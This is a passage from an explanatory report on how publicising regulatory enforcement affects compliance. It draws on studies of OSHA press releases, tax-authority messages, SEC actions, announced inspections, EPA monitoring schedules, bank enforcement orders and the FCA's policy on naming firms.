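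A more serious problem is that workers can respond to news about safety by calling OSHA. Complaints prompted about a fifth of the inspections in Johnson's sample. If unionised workers are more willing to complain, or better at it, a press release that draws their attention to hazards raises the actual probability of detection as well as the pressure on wages and conditions. Managers who expected this would improve compliance most in areas with strong unions, as Johnson found, but they would do so for fear of being reported. His phrase "costly responses from workers" could describe complaints to the regulator as well as resignations.

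Researchers could test this by checking whether complaints from nearby workplaces rose after a press release, and whether they rose more where unions were strong. A rise would show that publicity had made detection more likely. No rise would be harder to interpret, because employers might have fixed the hazards before anyone complained. The inspection database records why each visit happened, and Johnson has made his data and code public, so researchers could at least start with existing records.

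Differences between local newspapers help to show that the news itself reduced violations. Papers that serve a small area are more likely to cover an OSHA press release than papers that serve a large one. At workplaces between 5 and 50 km away, violations fell by 1.29 per inspection where the main paper served few postcodes, and by 0.42 where it served many. But managers, workers and customers all read the same paper, so every explanation would predict a larger effect where coverage is better.

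Together, the three tests make it unlikely that managers everywhere just raised their estimate of how often OSHA inspects. Workers probably had a lot to do with the result, but beliefs about detection may still have mattered, because employers may have feared workers' reports to OSHA as much as their bargaining. David Michaels, who ran OSHA while the policy was in force, told *Safety+Health* that some employers may take a press release as a reminder to do the right thing, while others may want to avoid an inspection.

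### Warning firms about prison or exposure

*The $100 Million Nudge* (Holz, List and colleagues, 2022) examined the fear of punishment and the fear of exposure more directly, in an experiment with the Dominican Republic's tax authority that sent messages to 56,310 firms. Some messages emphasised that tax evaders could go to prison, and others that the authority could make their evasion public. According to a summary on an economics blog, *Holz, List, Zentner, Cardoza, and Zentner (2020) on Nudging Tax Compliance* (2022), the comparison message may have mentioned only the coming deadline for tax returns.

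The firms had paid $800 million in tax in the year before the experiment, and the messages about prison and exposure raised revenue by $184 million. These messages described what happens to evaders who are caught, which the formula represents as F for prison and R for exposure, but not how many are caught. The response therefore suggests that drawing attention to the consequences of being caught can improve compliance even if the regulator says nothing new about p.

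Firms' beliefs about the probability of detection, p, may still have changed. The letters in Uruguay showed that it is hard to tell how a message from a tax authority affects its reader, and a firm that receives an email about prison may well wonder whether the authority has noticed something in its returns. The $184 million figure also combines the two messages, so we can't tell from it whether firms feared exposure as much as prison. The firms also received a private warning about what might happen to them, whereas OSHA's press releases showed employers what had happened to someone else.

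The 2020 version of the study also included more than 28,000 self-employed people. In it, Holz and colleagues found that the messages worked mainly by reducing the tax exemptions that people and firms claimed. This suggests that many recipients reconsidered a particular entry on their returns. It is less clear that they became more honest in general, since firms in Uganda had corrected the figures the authority could check but offset much of the change elsewhere.

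Larger firms responded more strongly to the warnings than smaller ones, even though they employ tax advisers who already know the penalties. They may have more to lose from exposure, or their advisers may be paid to take such messages seriously. Their response also matters far more for revenue, because the largest firms in the sample pay 84 percent of all corporate income tax in the country.

### When investors sue a competitor

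In financial reporting, private investors as well as regulators can take action against a company that misleads investors. *The Deterrence Effects of SEC Enforcement and Class Action Litigation* (Jennings, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2011) studied whether SEC enforcement against one company led its peers to comply better. It also examined class actions, in which investors sue a company as a group.

The study covered 474 SEC actions over misstated accounts and 1,111 class actions, according to the law firm Stoll Berne. The firm says class actions without SEC involvement usually deterred other companies more than SEC actions without a class action did. Stoll Berne brings class actions and has an interest in presenting them as useful, so its summary deserves some caution.

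If that finding is right, the SEC's reputation can't fully explain the response, since companies also responded when the SEC had done nothing. But this doesn't mean they feared being named. A class action can cost a company a lot of money, and it shows competitors that investors' lawyers are reading accounts closely. A competitor might reasonably conclude that someone other than the SEC was now more likely to catch it. Companies may also become more careful after a scandal because their own auditors start asking harder questions.

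Kedia and Rajgopal, in *Do the SEC's Enforcement Preferences Affect Corporate Misconduct?*, found that companies were less likely to restate their accounts (publicly correct earlier figures) if they were near the SEC's offices or in areas where it had been more active in the past. They treated both location and past enforcement as signs of how much a company knows about SEC enforcement.

Restatements, like inspection records, can miss violations, because a company that never corrects a false figure looks honest. But the SEC was more likely to investigate companies close to its offices, so it probably should have uncovered more errors there and forced more restatements. Those companies had fewer restatements, which suggests that they reported more accurately, unless they differed from distant companies in some other way.

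Companies near an SEC office may have heard more about enforcement, but they also faced a higher risk of investigation. If their managers thought detection was more likely than managers elsewhere did, that belief was accurate. It is therefore difficult to attribute their compliance to information alone.

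## When does telling firms more about enforcement weaken deterrence?

If a regulator publishes nothing about its enforcement, firms have to guess their risk of being caught, and they may guess too high. Jeremy Bentham used a similar idea in the 18th century when he designed the panopticon, a circular prison in which a single observer at the centre could see into every cell without being seen. As Calford and DeAngelo explain in *Ambiguity and enforcement*, Bentham argued that inmates who never knew when they were being watched would behave as if they always were. A regulator with few inspectors would like firms to think the same way, but this becomes harder the more it publishes about those inspectors.

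The hypothetical firm from the earlier examples complies only if it believes p is above 0.20. If it believes p is 0.40, it complies, but it starts to violate once the regulator publishes an accurate figure of 0.12. Small firms in Uruguay overestimated their audit risk by about this much, yet they paid more tax after learning the true figure, so correcting an overestimate doesn't always reduce compliance, even though Becker's model predicts it will.

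Announcements can also show firms how to evade detection. Suppose a regulator explains that it caught a plant by comparing its emissions log with its fuel purchases. The next plant to falsify its log will know to falsify its fuel invoices too. The Ugandan sellers who moved their misreporting to sales that the tax authority couldn't check seem to have learned something similar.

Publicity may also suggest that violations are common, as the EPA's figure for significant noncompliance might. Such news lowers a manager's estimate of the risk. It also removes a reason to comply for anyone who complied because competitors seemed to be complying.

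How much a regulator helps violators avoid detection depends on what it publishes. Announcing a penalty against a named firm shows where inspectors have been, but reveals little about where they will go next if they choose each visit independently of earlier ones. An inspection schedule, a map of coverage or a description of detection methods is far more useful to a violator. The clearest evidence that firms or governments exploit official information comes from a published schedule, and this evidence doesn't show that news of a penalty reduces compliance.

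### Ten sites and two inspectors

Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, asks when an authority should announce what it will check. He studies school exams, using police and speeding drivers as a metaphor. An exam can cover only part of a syllabus, just as police can watch only some of the roads. Keeping the topics secret gives students a weak reason to study everything, while announcing them gives students a strong reason to study those topics and no reason to study the rest. Lazear concludes that incentives need to be concentrated in this way when the desired action is burdensome.

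Suppose two inspectors cover ten sites, each run by a different firm, and each inspector can visit one site a year. Inspectors find any violation at the sites they visit, and the regulator always punishes it. If the regulator picks two sites at random and keeps them secret, every firm faces a 20 percent chance of detection. If it announces the two sites, those firms face certain detection and the other eight face none.

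Whether secrecy is better depends on how much risk it takes to make a firm comply. With a penalty of 50 million, a firm that gains 7.5 million from violating will comply if the risk exceeds 15 percent, and one that gains 15 million will comply only if it exceeds 30 percent. The last two columns of the table show how many of the ten firms comply if they all have the same threshold.

| What the regulator announces | Risk of detection | Comply, if the threshold is 15% | Comply, if the threshold is 30% |
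|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% at all ten sites | 10 | 0 |
| The two sites it will inspect | 100% at two, 0% at eight | 2 | 2 |
| Six sites, of which it will inspect two | 33% at six, 0% at four | 6 | 6 |

Secrecy deters every firm when violating is only slightly profitable, and any announcement weakens that deterrence. If violating is more profitable, a 20 percent risk deters no firms, and the regulator does better by telling some of them that they face a much higher risk.

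Naming the exact sites is wasteful even then, because a firm that would comply at a 31 percent risk of inspection doesn't need to face a 100 percent risk. The regulator deters three times as many firms by publishing a list of six sites and keeping secret which two it will visit. The average risk is 20 percent in all three rows. Hernández, Neeman and Zultan (2023), in *Deterrence of Unwanted Behavior*, describe this kind of choice as splitting one probability of punishment into a higher one in some places and a lower one elsewhere.

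Some firms take more risk of inspection to deter than others, and a regulator may not know which ones. Suppose seven of the ten firms comply when the risk is above 15 percent and the other three only when it is above 30 percent. Secrecy now deters seven firms and the six-site list deters six. The regulator can do better with the same two inspectors by announcing a 30.5 percent risk at three sites and 15.5 percent at the other seven. All three firms at the higher-risk sites then comply, as do an average of 4.9 of the others, for a total of 7.9. The regulator should therefore say that some sites face more scrutiny without promising to leave the rest alone. Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010), in *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns*, criticise Lazear's model for allowing only announcements that leave the unannounced sites with no risk at all.

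### Announced speed checks in Belgium

Eeckhout and colleagues worked out when an announced crackdown is better than even coverage. Write V(p) for the share of people who offend when they know they face a detection probability of p. If police resources allow an average probability of P, even coverage produces an offence rate of V(P). A crackdown puts a share s of the population under a higher probability pH and leaves the rest under a lower one, pL. The offence rate is then

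s × V(pH) + (1 − s) × V(pL), where s × pH + (1 − s) × pL = P

A crackdown leads to less offending than even coverage if small amounts of risk deter few people and larger amounts deter many more. If each additional point of risk deters fewer people than the last, even coverage works best. Eeckhout and colleagues also show that police never need more than two levels of scrutiny to get the best result.

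In Eeckhout and colleagues' model, crackdowns can work even when people know exactly where and when the risk is low, as long as they can't easily move there. Some criminologists had instead explained crackdowns as a bluff, in which a show of force leads offenders to overestimate the risk after the police have gone. Eeckhout and colleagues object that this requires offenders to be wrong repeatedly. Their own condition, that people can't easily move, may often fail for companies, since one with several plants could shift its riskiest work to a plant outside the crackdown.

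They applied the model to the Belgian province of Eastern Flanders, where police announced radar checks in newspapers, on the radio, online, and in shops and restaurants. Each announcement gave a stretch of highway 30 to 40 km long and a six-hour period, but not the radar's position, the direction of traffic it would cover or how long it would stay. Police planned the announcements at least a month ahead and rotated them among the roads, so the announcements weren't a response to a sudden rise in speeding. Police also ran some unannounced checks. The data cover 6.5 million vehicles that passed a radar between 2000 and 2003.

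| Highway | Chance of a radar check, no announcement | Chance after an announcement | Fall in the share of drivers speeding |
|---|---|---|---|
| A10 | 0.8% | 20% | 5 to 15.5% |
| A14 | 1.7% | 24% | 8 to 18.7% |

The falls are given as ranges because Eeckhout and colleagues used three statistical models. On a third, shorter highway, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero after they accounted for traffic, holidays and other conditions.

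Drivers slowed down, but not by much given that a check had become roughly 15 to 24 times as likely. Perhaps a one-in-four chance of a ticket isn't enough to stop most people who speed, or perhaps many of them never heard the announcement. Eeckhout and colleagues calculated the probabilities from police records, assuming that drivers' expectations were accurate, and had no direct measure of what drivers believed.

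The data also can't show whether announcing the checks was better than hiding them. Researchers would need a comparison with a similar province where police kept every check secret, or evidence of how drivers respond to risks between 2 and 20 percent, which the Belgian drivers almost never faced. Eeckhout and colleagues could test whether the police behaved in the way that is optimal in the model. When the number of tickets the police could issue more than doubled between 2000 and 2002, they made about five times as many announced checks and kept the risk during each one roughly the same. This matches the model's prediction about the police but provides little evidence about deterrence.

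### A public calendar for pollution monitors

American air pollution rules are better evidence of what happens when everyone knows the regulator's schedule. The EPA requires counties to keep the concentration of fine particles, such as soot and sulphates, below national limits. Because someone has to collect the filters from each particle monitor and send them to a laboratory, the EPA lets many sites take a reading only one day in six. Older EPA estimates put the cost of this schedule at about $21,000 a year per site, compared with $41,000 for daily readings. At the end of each year, the EPA publishes the next year's monitoring days on its website.

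Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite images to measure particles on days when the monitors were off, at 1,193 sites in 563 counties from 2001 to 2013. Pollution was 1.6 percent higher on unmonitored days than on monitored ones, a gap about as large as the usual difference between weekdays and weekends. Few natural causes could explain a difference that recurs every sixth day, and two further comparisons suggest that the monitoring schedule is the cause. Sites with daily monitors showed no such cycle, and at 490 sites that closed during the period, the gap disappeared afterwards.

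The gap was much larger than average when a bad reading would have mattered. It was more than 7 percent when a county's readings in the previous month had exceeded the annual limit of 15 micrograms per cubic metre, and zero when they had been far below it. If a 7 percent gap persisted for a whole year, a county whose monitor showed an average of 14.5 micrograms would actually have averaged about 15.3, and would wrongly appear to comply.

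When monitors closed, pollution rose on what had been the monitored days and changed little on the others. Zou concludes that polluting activity had been lower than normal one day in six, with little sign that it had moved to the other five. The calendar therefore seems to have deterred some pollution on monitored days and made official readings misleading, without making the air dirtier than it would have been with no monitor. A secret schedule might have reduced pollution every day, or a one-in-six chance of being monitored might have been too small to reduce it on any day. Zou had no secretly monitored sites with which to test this.

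The response came from city authorities as well as factories. The EPA judges whole counties, and a county that exceeds the limit can lose federal highway money and face stricter rules for its industry. When city authorities expect bad air, they can issue public warnings that ask people to drive less and save energy. Zou examined 6,232 warnings and found that authorities were about 10 percent more likely to issue one on a monitored day. A factory would have had trouble gaming the readings alone, since it typically didn't see the latest results and its neighbours' smoke also affected them.

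Keeping the calendar secret might not have helped much, because local agencies also need to know when to run their monitors. They may even skip readings when they expect high pollution. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested more than 1,300 American monitors for signs of this and found groups of suspicious monitors in 14 metropolitan areas. More frequent readings look like a better remedy. At sites with a reading every third day, Zou's estimate of the gap was below 0.3 percent and not statistically significant, although he did find a significant gap at those with no daily monitor nearby.

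### How quickly fear wears off

If publicity deters firms by making them overestimate the risk of being caught, its effect may fade as they correct the mistake. Sherman (1990) found signs of this in a review of 18 police crackdowns on offences such as drunk driving and drug dealing. Fifteen seemed to reduce offending at first, but most of the long ones then lost some of their effect, in some cases while the police were still there in force. He suggested that offenders initially overestimate their chance of being caught and return to crime as they learn the actual risk. In the five cases with data from after the crackdown, some deterrence remained. Sherman therefore recommended short crackdowns that move from place to place. According to Eeckhout and colleagues, he wanted police to publicise the start widely and keep the end secret, and he warned that the bluff would stop working if overused.

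A randomised experiment in Philadelphia supports only part of this. In the summer of 2009, police sent 240 new officers to patrol on foot in 60 areas with a lot of violent crime. Some areas had patrols for 22 weeks and others for 12. In *Foot Patrol in Violent Crime Hot Spots*, Sorg, Haberman and colleagues (2013) found that the effect on crime faded during the 22-week patrols but not during the 12-week ones, which agrees with Sherman's account of how offenders learn. But none of the areas kept any benefit over the control areas after the experiment ended. Some commanders continued foot patrols afterwards, though less often and sometimes in other places, which if anything should have helped the effect last.

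Neither study measured what offenders believed. Crime may have returned because people who had moved elsewhere came back, as Sorg and colleagues think possible, or because the officers became less energetic.

Companies may take much longer than street offenders to correct an exaggerated fear of being caught. A drug dealer can see how many police are around every evening, while a factory manager might see an inspector once in several years. A firm that is too afraid to break the rules also never learns that it would have got away with it. It can still notice that no inspector has visited for five years, so an exaggerated fear of inspections should fade faster than an exaggerated fear of being reported by an employee.

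### Does an unknown risk deter more than a known one?

A regulator could also hope that firms dislike not knowing their odds of being caught, which economists call ambiguity aversion. This differs from overestimating the risk, because a firm can estimate the average risk correctly and still be troubled by how uncertain that estimate is.

Suppose our hypothetical firm knows that p is 0.18. It would need a p of 0.20 to comply, so it violates. Now suppose it knows only that p is either 0.06 or 0.30, with equal chances. The average is still 0.18, so a firm that cares only about averages still violates. A cautious firm that gives the worse possibility twice the weight of the better one will act as if p were 0.22 and comply. An optimistic firm that does the reverse will act as if p were 0.14, so hiding the exact value of p will make it even more willing to violate.

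In Calford and DeAngelo's theory, an agency that wants to minimise offending should hide how it deploys its resources if offenders dislike uncertainty, and reveal it if they like uncertainty. An agency that wants to issue as many penalties as possible should do the opposite, which is a reason to be wary of a regulator's preference for secrecy if its managers are judged on the number of cases they bring. Calford and DeAngelo tested the theory in a laboratory experiment in which drivers chose between two roads and police decided how to divide their checks. Participants' attitudes to uncertainty affected their choices, and those who played the police came close to the best policy given those attitudes.

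Other laboratory evidence gives secrecy less support. Calford and DeAngelo cite a tax-compliance experiment by Salmon and Shniderman (2019), which found at best weak signs that people disliked ambiguity. Participants responded to changes in the probability of punishment much as the standard model predicts when they knew the probability, but very little when they didn't. This suggests that a regulator that hires more inspectors may get little extra deterrence for the money if firms don't know the odds of punishment before or after.

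The subjects in these experiments were individuals making small decisions in a laboratory. Companies might be more averse to ambiguity than those subjects, because a manager who has to justify a gamble to a board would rather be able to state the probability of detection. They might also be less averse, because they can pay lawyers to estimate that probability.

### When firms find out anyway

Secrecy works only if firms can't find out elsewhere which sites will be inspected. In the ten-site example with a 15 percent threshold, secrecy deters all ten firms. If a leak tells every firm which two sites will be inspected, eight start violating. If the leak reaches only four firms, none of them due for inspection, those four violate and the other six still comply. The regulator has then in effect rewarded the firms with the best contacts, whereas an announcement would at least have treated all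 ten alike.

Even without a leak, firms can learn where a regulator inspects. Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues (2024), in *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources*, studied a randomised crackdown on drunk driving in India and modelled offenders as people who discover where enforcement is by trying different options. While offenders are still learning, police can gain from concentrating on the most productive location, but once offenders have learned, they can avoid it. On this account, secrecy delays firms' learning, and the length of the delay depends on how often the regulator changes its pattern. If it quietly inspects the same two sites every year, firms will soon know which ones.

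Even when secrecy succeeds, it also makes the agency harder to hold to account. If outsiders don't know how many sites the agency inspects or how it chooses them, legislators can't tell whether it is doing its job, and firms can't tell whether it spares their competitors. Zou could expose the gaming of pollution monitors partly because the EPA's monitoring calendar was public.

A regulator can avoid some of this conflict by publishing only after it inspects. In the ten-site example, it could keep its plans secret and name the two inspected sites at the end of each year. As long as it draws the next two at random from all ten, firms learn that the 20 percent risk is real but not which of them will be next. That helps if their threshold is 15 percent. If it is 30 percent and firms had been complying because they overestimated the risk, they will gradually learn the true risk from the annual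 lists, and the regulator will need more inspectors or heavier penalties to keep them complying.

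## What does publication do to the regulator and to the named firm?

Unlike a single press release, a law that makes an agency publish all its enforcement decisions lets outsiders see whom the agency has punished and whom it has left alone. This may change the true probability of detection, because officials who expect criticism may look harder for violations. They may also punish more of the violations they already know about, or favour cases that are easy to defend in public.

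### Bank orders before and after 1989

American bank regulators have been able to issue formal enforcement orders since 1966. An order tells a bank to fix a problem such as careless lending or too little capital, and regulators usually issue one only after informal pressure has failed. For more than twenty years, they did not announce these orders. In 1985, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, proposed publishing them. Banks warned that depositors would panic, and only 57 of the 768 letters the FDIC received were in favour. The proposal stalled until a wave of failures among savings-and-loan associations, which mainly made home loans, led Congress to pass a reform law in August 1989 that, among other things, required regulators to publish every final order.

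Kleymenova and Tomy (2022) found in *Observing Enforcement* that once their orders were made public, regulators issued more of them, intervened sooner and relied more on publicly visible signs of trouble. The numbers below come from working papers of 2019 and 2020 and may differ from those in the published article.

To compare the two periods, Kleymenova and Tomy (2019), in *Regulators’ Disclosure Decisions*, identified secret orders from 1985 onwards. They used the notices that regulators published when lifting orders after 1989, which gave the bank's name and the date of the original order. Their sample runs to 1997 and contains 1,105 banks that received a serious order for the first time and 920 similar banks that received none. After adjusting for size, capital and other characteristics, they estimated that a bank was five times as likely to receive an order once orders were public.

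That figure is probably too high, because the method misses any secret order that ended before the law changed. Orders took two to four years to resolve on average. If every order had lasted three years, the researchers would have missed all those issued before August 1986, or about a third of the secret orders they were looking for. Adding these back would still leave a threefold increase, so the missed orders are unlikely to explain the whole result.

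The 2019 paper also compared banks at the 75th percentile of various measures with banks at the 25th. A value of 1 in the table means the two groups were equally likely to receive an order.

| Measure on which the bank ranks high | Relative chance of an order, secret period | Relative chance of an order, public period |
|---|---|---|
| Loans and other assets in trouble | 1.27 | 1.81 |
| Capital | 0.98 | 0.55 |
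| Profitability | about 1 | 0.76 |

These measures come from banks' regular reports, so after 1989 an outsider could see that a bank was weak and that its regulator had done nothing. The change looks smaller in the 2020 version, at least for troubled assets, where the figure rose only from 1.48 to 1.75.

A bank with visibly poor accounts therefore had good reason to raise its estimate of p, the chance of being caught and punished, but a bank hiding its problems had less reason to. The second bank's chance of being caught may even have fallen if examiners put less effort into finding problems the public couldn't see, a possibility Kleymenova and Tomy take from earlier theoretical work. The number of orders doesn't show whether examiners found more problems, because regulators may have issued formal orders where they would previously have used informal agreements. As with the fined paper mills,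 the clearest change is in the chance of formal punishment once the regulator knows about a problem.

### Was it publicity or the crisis?

Regulators issue more orders after any banking crisis, and the years after 1989 followed a severe one. The same law gave them more powers and allowed larger penalties. Regulators might have become stricter even if their orders had stayed secret.

Kleymenova and Tomy addressed this by leaving out the years just after the law and using 1994 to 1998 as the public period, which gave similar results. The increase also remained after they adjusted for each bank's distance from its regulator's office and for how lenient state regulators were. These adjustments help, but a regulator with more money and stronger powers could become stricter everywhere, whatever the distance. Kleymenova and Tomy accept in the 2019 paper that they can't completely rule this out.

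Differences between counties are better evidence. According to Chicago Booth's summary of the 2020 version, regulators became 40 percent more likely to issue orders in counties with more newspapers per person than in other counties, and intervened 31 percent faster there. The crisis and the new powers affected the whole country, so they don't readily explain these differences. Counties with many newspapers may differ in other ways, such as having more small banks, but publicity explains the pattern better than the crisis alone does.

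The orders also became 46 percent longer on average, contained more standard wording, and required 5.5 more years of education to understand. Officials may have been protecting themselves against criticism or lawsuits, or lawyers may have wanted longer documents because the underlying law had become more complicated. Either way, a bank that reads another bank's order to find out what regulators expect learns less from stock phrases than from a plain account of what went wrong.

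### What happened to the named banks

Depositors withdrew money from banks that received public orders. Compared with banks under secret orders, these banks lost an additional 3.2 to 7 percent of their deposits, depending on how the 2019 paper matched the two groups. This comparison comes closest to isolating the effect of publicity, because both groups had received orders.

Other estimates are larger, but they combine the effect of publicity with the effects of the order itself and the bank's own troubles. Compared with banks that had no order, banks under public orders lost 24.9 percent of their uninsured deposits and 15 percent of their insured ones. *Supervisory enforcement actions and bank deposits* (Delis, Staikouras and Tsoumas, 2019) used data from 2000 to 2014 and found smaller falls of 14.5 and 7.4 percent in the year after an order. Every final order in that period was public,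 so there were no secret ones to compare with.

A bank under a regulator's order may also choose to shrink, which would reduce its deposits even if no customer had read about the order. But the named banks paid slightly higher interest on core deposits than other banks did, and a bank that wanted fewer deposits would have no reason to pay more for them. Deposits also fell more where a local newspaper had covered the order, which happened in about one case in ten. This evidence is weaker because the comparison did not adjust for lasting differences between banks, and newspapers may prefer to write about the banks in the worst trouble.

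Chicago Booth's *Disclosure of Supervisory Actions and Deposit Volatility* found that some of the damage was temporary, because deposits returned in the years after regulators lifted an order. It also found that publication made deposits less stable at neighbouring banks that regulators had not named.

In the 2020 version, banks under public orders were 36 to 45 percent more likely to fail than banks under secret ones. They also failed 74 percent faster, or nearly nine months earlier, even though their capital had improved. Publicity plausibly contributed, since the banks lost deposits, but its share of the failures remains uncertain. The 2019 paper found that regulators had become more likely to issue orders to banks that were about to fail, so the public orders may have covered more banks that would have failed anyway. Congress also passed a law in 1991 that required regulators to close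 banks promptly once their capital had almost run out. On the other hand, regulators were stepping in earlier, which should have lengthened the time between an order and a failure.

If a bank can't be saved, closing it nine months sooner may spare the insurance fund some losses, so a faster failure isn't always worse. The case against publication is much stronger when the bank would have recovered if its depositors had stayed.

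### The SEC's letters to listed companies

The SEC made a similar change with much milder documents. Its staff regularly review listed companies' reports and, when something needs explaining, send a comment letter that asks about it and carries no penalty. Outsiders could obtain these letters only through a freedom-of-information request until 2004, when the SEC announced that it would put them online.

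In *The effect of enforcement transparency*, Duro, Heese and Ormazabal (2019) asked whether publication made the letters more effective. They obtained private letters through their own requests so that they could compare reviews before and after the change, from 1998 to 2013. They mainly measured how strongly a company's share price reacted to its earnings announcements. A stronger reaction suggests that investors find the figures more informative.

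The reaction was about 10 percent stronger in the year after a public review than in the year before. Private reviews had no clear effect. After public reviews, companies also made fewer accounting adjustments that depend on managers' judgement and were less likely to restate their accounts later.

These companies may have improved because investors were now reading the letters or because the SEC was doing its job better. The improvement was larger at companies with big, long-term institutional investors, which supports the investor explanation. The evidence about the SEC was mixed, because its letters became shorter and covered fewer topics but more supervisors worked on them. The bank orders, by contrast, had become longer.

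Better evidence about the SEC's effort comes from records of which documents its staff opened in the agency's online database. Rui Guo and Xiaoli Tian's *Regulatory Transparency and Regulators’ Effort* (Duke University, 2024) found that after letters became public, staff opened more companies' filings and read a larger share of each filing's documents. The filings they reviewed also became more likely to draw a letter. Companies with signs of possible fraud were more likely to be investigated after receiving a letter, and this link grew stronger once letters were public. Hutton and Shu, whose study is described in Boston College's *Greater SEC transparency leads to better enforcement and worthier shareholder suits* (2021), found that the SEC sent more letters and better targeted companies that later had to correct their accounts.

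This is the most direct evidence that publication can raise the true detection probability, because the SEC finds errors by reading documents. But SEC staff can open a file without understanding it. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 had also required the SEC to review every listed company at least once every three years, so some of the extra reading might have happened without publication.

Both the bank orders and the comment letters became public under a general rule. Studies of such rules are weak evidence about an agency that issues a press release only when it wants attention, since its officials can keep their weaker decisions out of view. The bank and SEC studies also mostly followed the firms that regulators had acted on, so they don't show whether other firms complied more. Duro and colleagues say companies might read their competitors' letters, work out what the SEC was looking for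 and misreport something else.

### Choosing the moment

Regulators who aren't bound by such a rule can choose when to publish as well as what. Joshua Blank and Daniel Levin (2010), in *When Is Tax Enforcement Publicized?*, studied press releases in which the US Justice Department's Tax Division named people and businesses it had taken action against. Between 2003 and 2009, the division issued a disproportionately large number of these in the weeks before 15 April, the deadline for personal tax returns.

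Blank and Levin think officials timed the releases deliberately, to influence what taxpayers believed about audits and penalties while they were preparing their returns. This would make sense if news wears off quickly, since a taxpayer filing in April may remember a conviction announced in March but not one announced the previous June. A taxpayer who counted headlines in early April without allowing for the timing would also overestimate the year's enforcement. The study shows when officials issued the releases, but not whether anyone paid more tax because of them.

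### Naming firms under investigation

The timing of publication matters more to the named firm when the regulator hasn't yet decided whether the firm did anything wrong. The FCA's investigations lasted 42 months on average in 2023/24, so if it waited for a final penalty, other firms would typically learn about the misconduct that long after the investigation began. If it announced the investigation at the start, they could check their own conduct much sooner, but the FCA might name a firm that it would later clear.

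Until 2024, the FCA did not ordinarily confirm that it was investigating a firm, even if the firm had already disclosed the investigation. This policy had barely changed since 2001. In 2022, a parliamentary committee pressed for more openness after examining how the FCA handled the British Steel pension scheme.

The FCA's proposed replacement was a public interest test. According to Mondaq's *Transparency in enforcement*, the test listed six factors in favour of announcing an investigation and three against, with no presumption either way. The same article says about two-thirds of current investigations might have met the test. The factors in favour included encouraging witnesses to come forward and addressing public concern. Mondaq's *Name and shame round two* explains that the original version expressly left out harm to the firm as a factor and gave firms only one day's notice.

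In November 2024, the FCA revised the proposal. It made the effect on the firm central to the test and extended the notice to ten business days, with two more days if it decided to make the announcement. It also added as a factor whether an announcement might seriously disrupt confidence in the market, and promised not to volunteer the names of firms already under investigation.

The objections continued. The FCA's *Our Enforcement Guide and greater transparency of our enforcement investigations* (2025) records that 61 of the 65 responses to the revised plan came from firms, their trade bodies and professional advisers. The count shows that these groups had the most at stake, but it does not show whether their objections were right.

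#### The case for naming

Consumers can't protect themselves from a firm if they don't know there is a problem. Consumer groups and whistleblower advocates also argued that publicity would show the public that the FCA was acting, and would put pressure on it to finish investigations or explain why it had dropped them. The experience of American banks and the SEC gives some support to the argument about pressure, since officials there seem to have worked differently once outsiders could see the results. Publicity might also bring witnesses forward, which would raise the chance of proving a violation and perhaps shorten the investigation.

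The FCA also argued that naming firms under investigation would have less effect than critics feared. On 1 June 2025, it had 40 open investigations into regulated, listed or publicly traded firms, and 22 were already public. The firms had disclosed 14 of those 22 themselves. The FCA's data suggested that share prices often did not react to announcements of regulatory activity, and that when they did react, they usually did so because the announcement indicated a large bill, such as compensation for customers.

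#### The case against

Respondents expected the public to treat an investigation as evidence of guilt, whatever caveats the FCA attached. About 65 percent of the FCA's enforcement cases had been ending without action. Lewis Silkin's *Naming but not for the purpose of shaming* (2024) reports a range of 10 to 12 new cases a year against regulated firms. If the FCA opened 12 and named the firms in two-thirds of them, it would name eight firms a year. If 65 percent of those cases also ended without action, about five of the eight firms would be named but never face any action.

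Not all of those five would be innocent. A regulator may drop a case because it can't prove a violation or because the firm has already fixed the problem. But none would have had a finding against it, and a later notice that the case had closed might not bring back customers who had left.

The FCA replied that it now chose its cases more carefully, and that none of its investigations into regulated firms opened since April 2023 had closed without action. This offers limited reassurance, because little more than two years had passed and investigations that would end without action might well still have been open. Five recent cases had reached a public outcome in under 16 months, but strong cases are the most likely to finish early.

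The share-price evidence also doesn't cover the many small firms that have no listed shares, and respondents thought publicity could destroy such firms. The deposit losses at American banks show that customers leave when a regulator names their bank. Those banks had received a final order, so an unproven suspicion might have a smaller effect, but the effect might also last longer if the investigation took a long time.

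Trade bodies objected to the FCA's discretion over naming firms as well as the harm to those firms. UK Finance (2025) pointed out that the FCA called its revised plan a "small incremental change" while also saying that the number of named cases would double. Both could be true if the starting number is very low. AFME, which represents financial firms, made the stronger argument that a sound policy shouldn't depend on the FCA opening few cases, since a crisis or a new enforcement team could increase the number.

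#### The compromise

The final policy keeps the old test of exceptional circumstances for most regulated firms. It also lets the FCA publish anonymised notices, confirm an investigation that the firm or a public body has already disclosed, and name those it suspects of providing financial services without authorisation or of certain crimes outside its normal remit. More than 60 percent of the FCA's investigations into firms concern unregulated businesses, over which it usually has no supervisory powers. The case for naming these businesses early is much stronger than for regulated firms, because a public warning may be the only quick way to stop them from taking more people's money.

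While a case is open, the FCA now relies on anonymised notices to deter other regulated firms. TheCityUK's *Our response to FCA CP24/2 ‘Our Enforcement Guide and publicising enforcement investigations’* claimed that announcing types of misconduct without names would deter better than naming. Such announcements would tell other firms what to check, and might persuade them that the FCA was looking. But if firms comply mainly because they fear being named, as Johnson thinks employers did after OSHA's press releases, anonymised notices omit the most effective part of the message.

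Announcements that don't name a firm can still cause harm. Some respondents recalled that news of an FCA review of life insurance in 2014 had unsettled the market for many insurers, whether or not they were under scrutiny. If readers can't tell which firm is in trouble, they may suspect all of them. This is also a reason for regulators to be cautious about anonymity when only a few firms could fit the description.

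The FCA plans to track whistleblowers' reasons for coming forward, along with signs that firms are fixing problems sooner. These measures may show whether anonymised notices are useful, but not whether naming firms would have worked better.

### Settling, fighting and owning up

Many regulators announce a case between these two points, when they bring formal charges. By then they have collected evidence, and the firm can answer a specific accusation. The SEC, for example, normally keeps an investigation confidential until it files charges or settles.

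When a regulator names a firm also affects whether the firm settles. Suppose the regulator offers to settle for 20 million. The firm could instead spend 5 million fighting the case, with a 60 percent chance of losing and paying 30 million. Being named would cost it another 20 million.

| When the regulator names the firm | Cost of settling | Expected cost of fighting | The firm's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
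| Never | 20 | 23 | Settles |
| Only if it settles or loses | 40 | 35 | Fights |
| When it brings charges | 40 | 43 | Settles |

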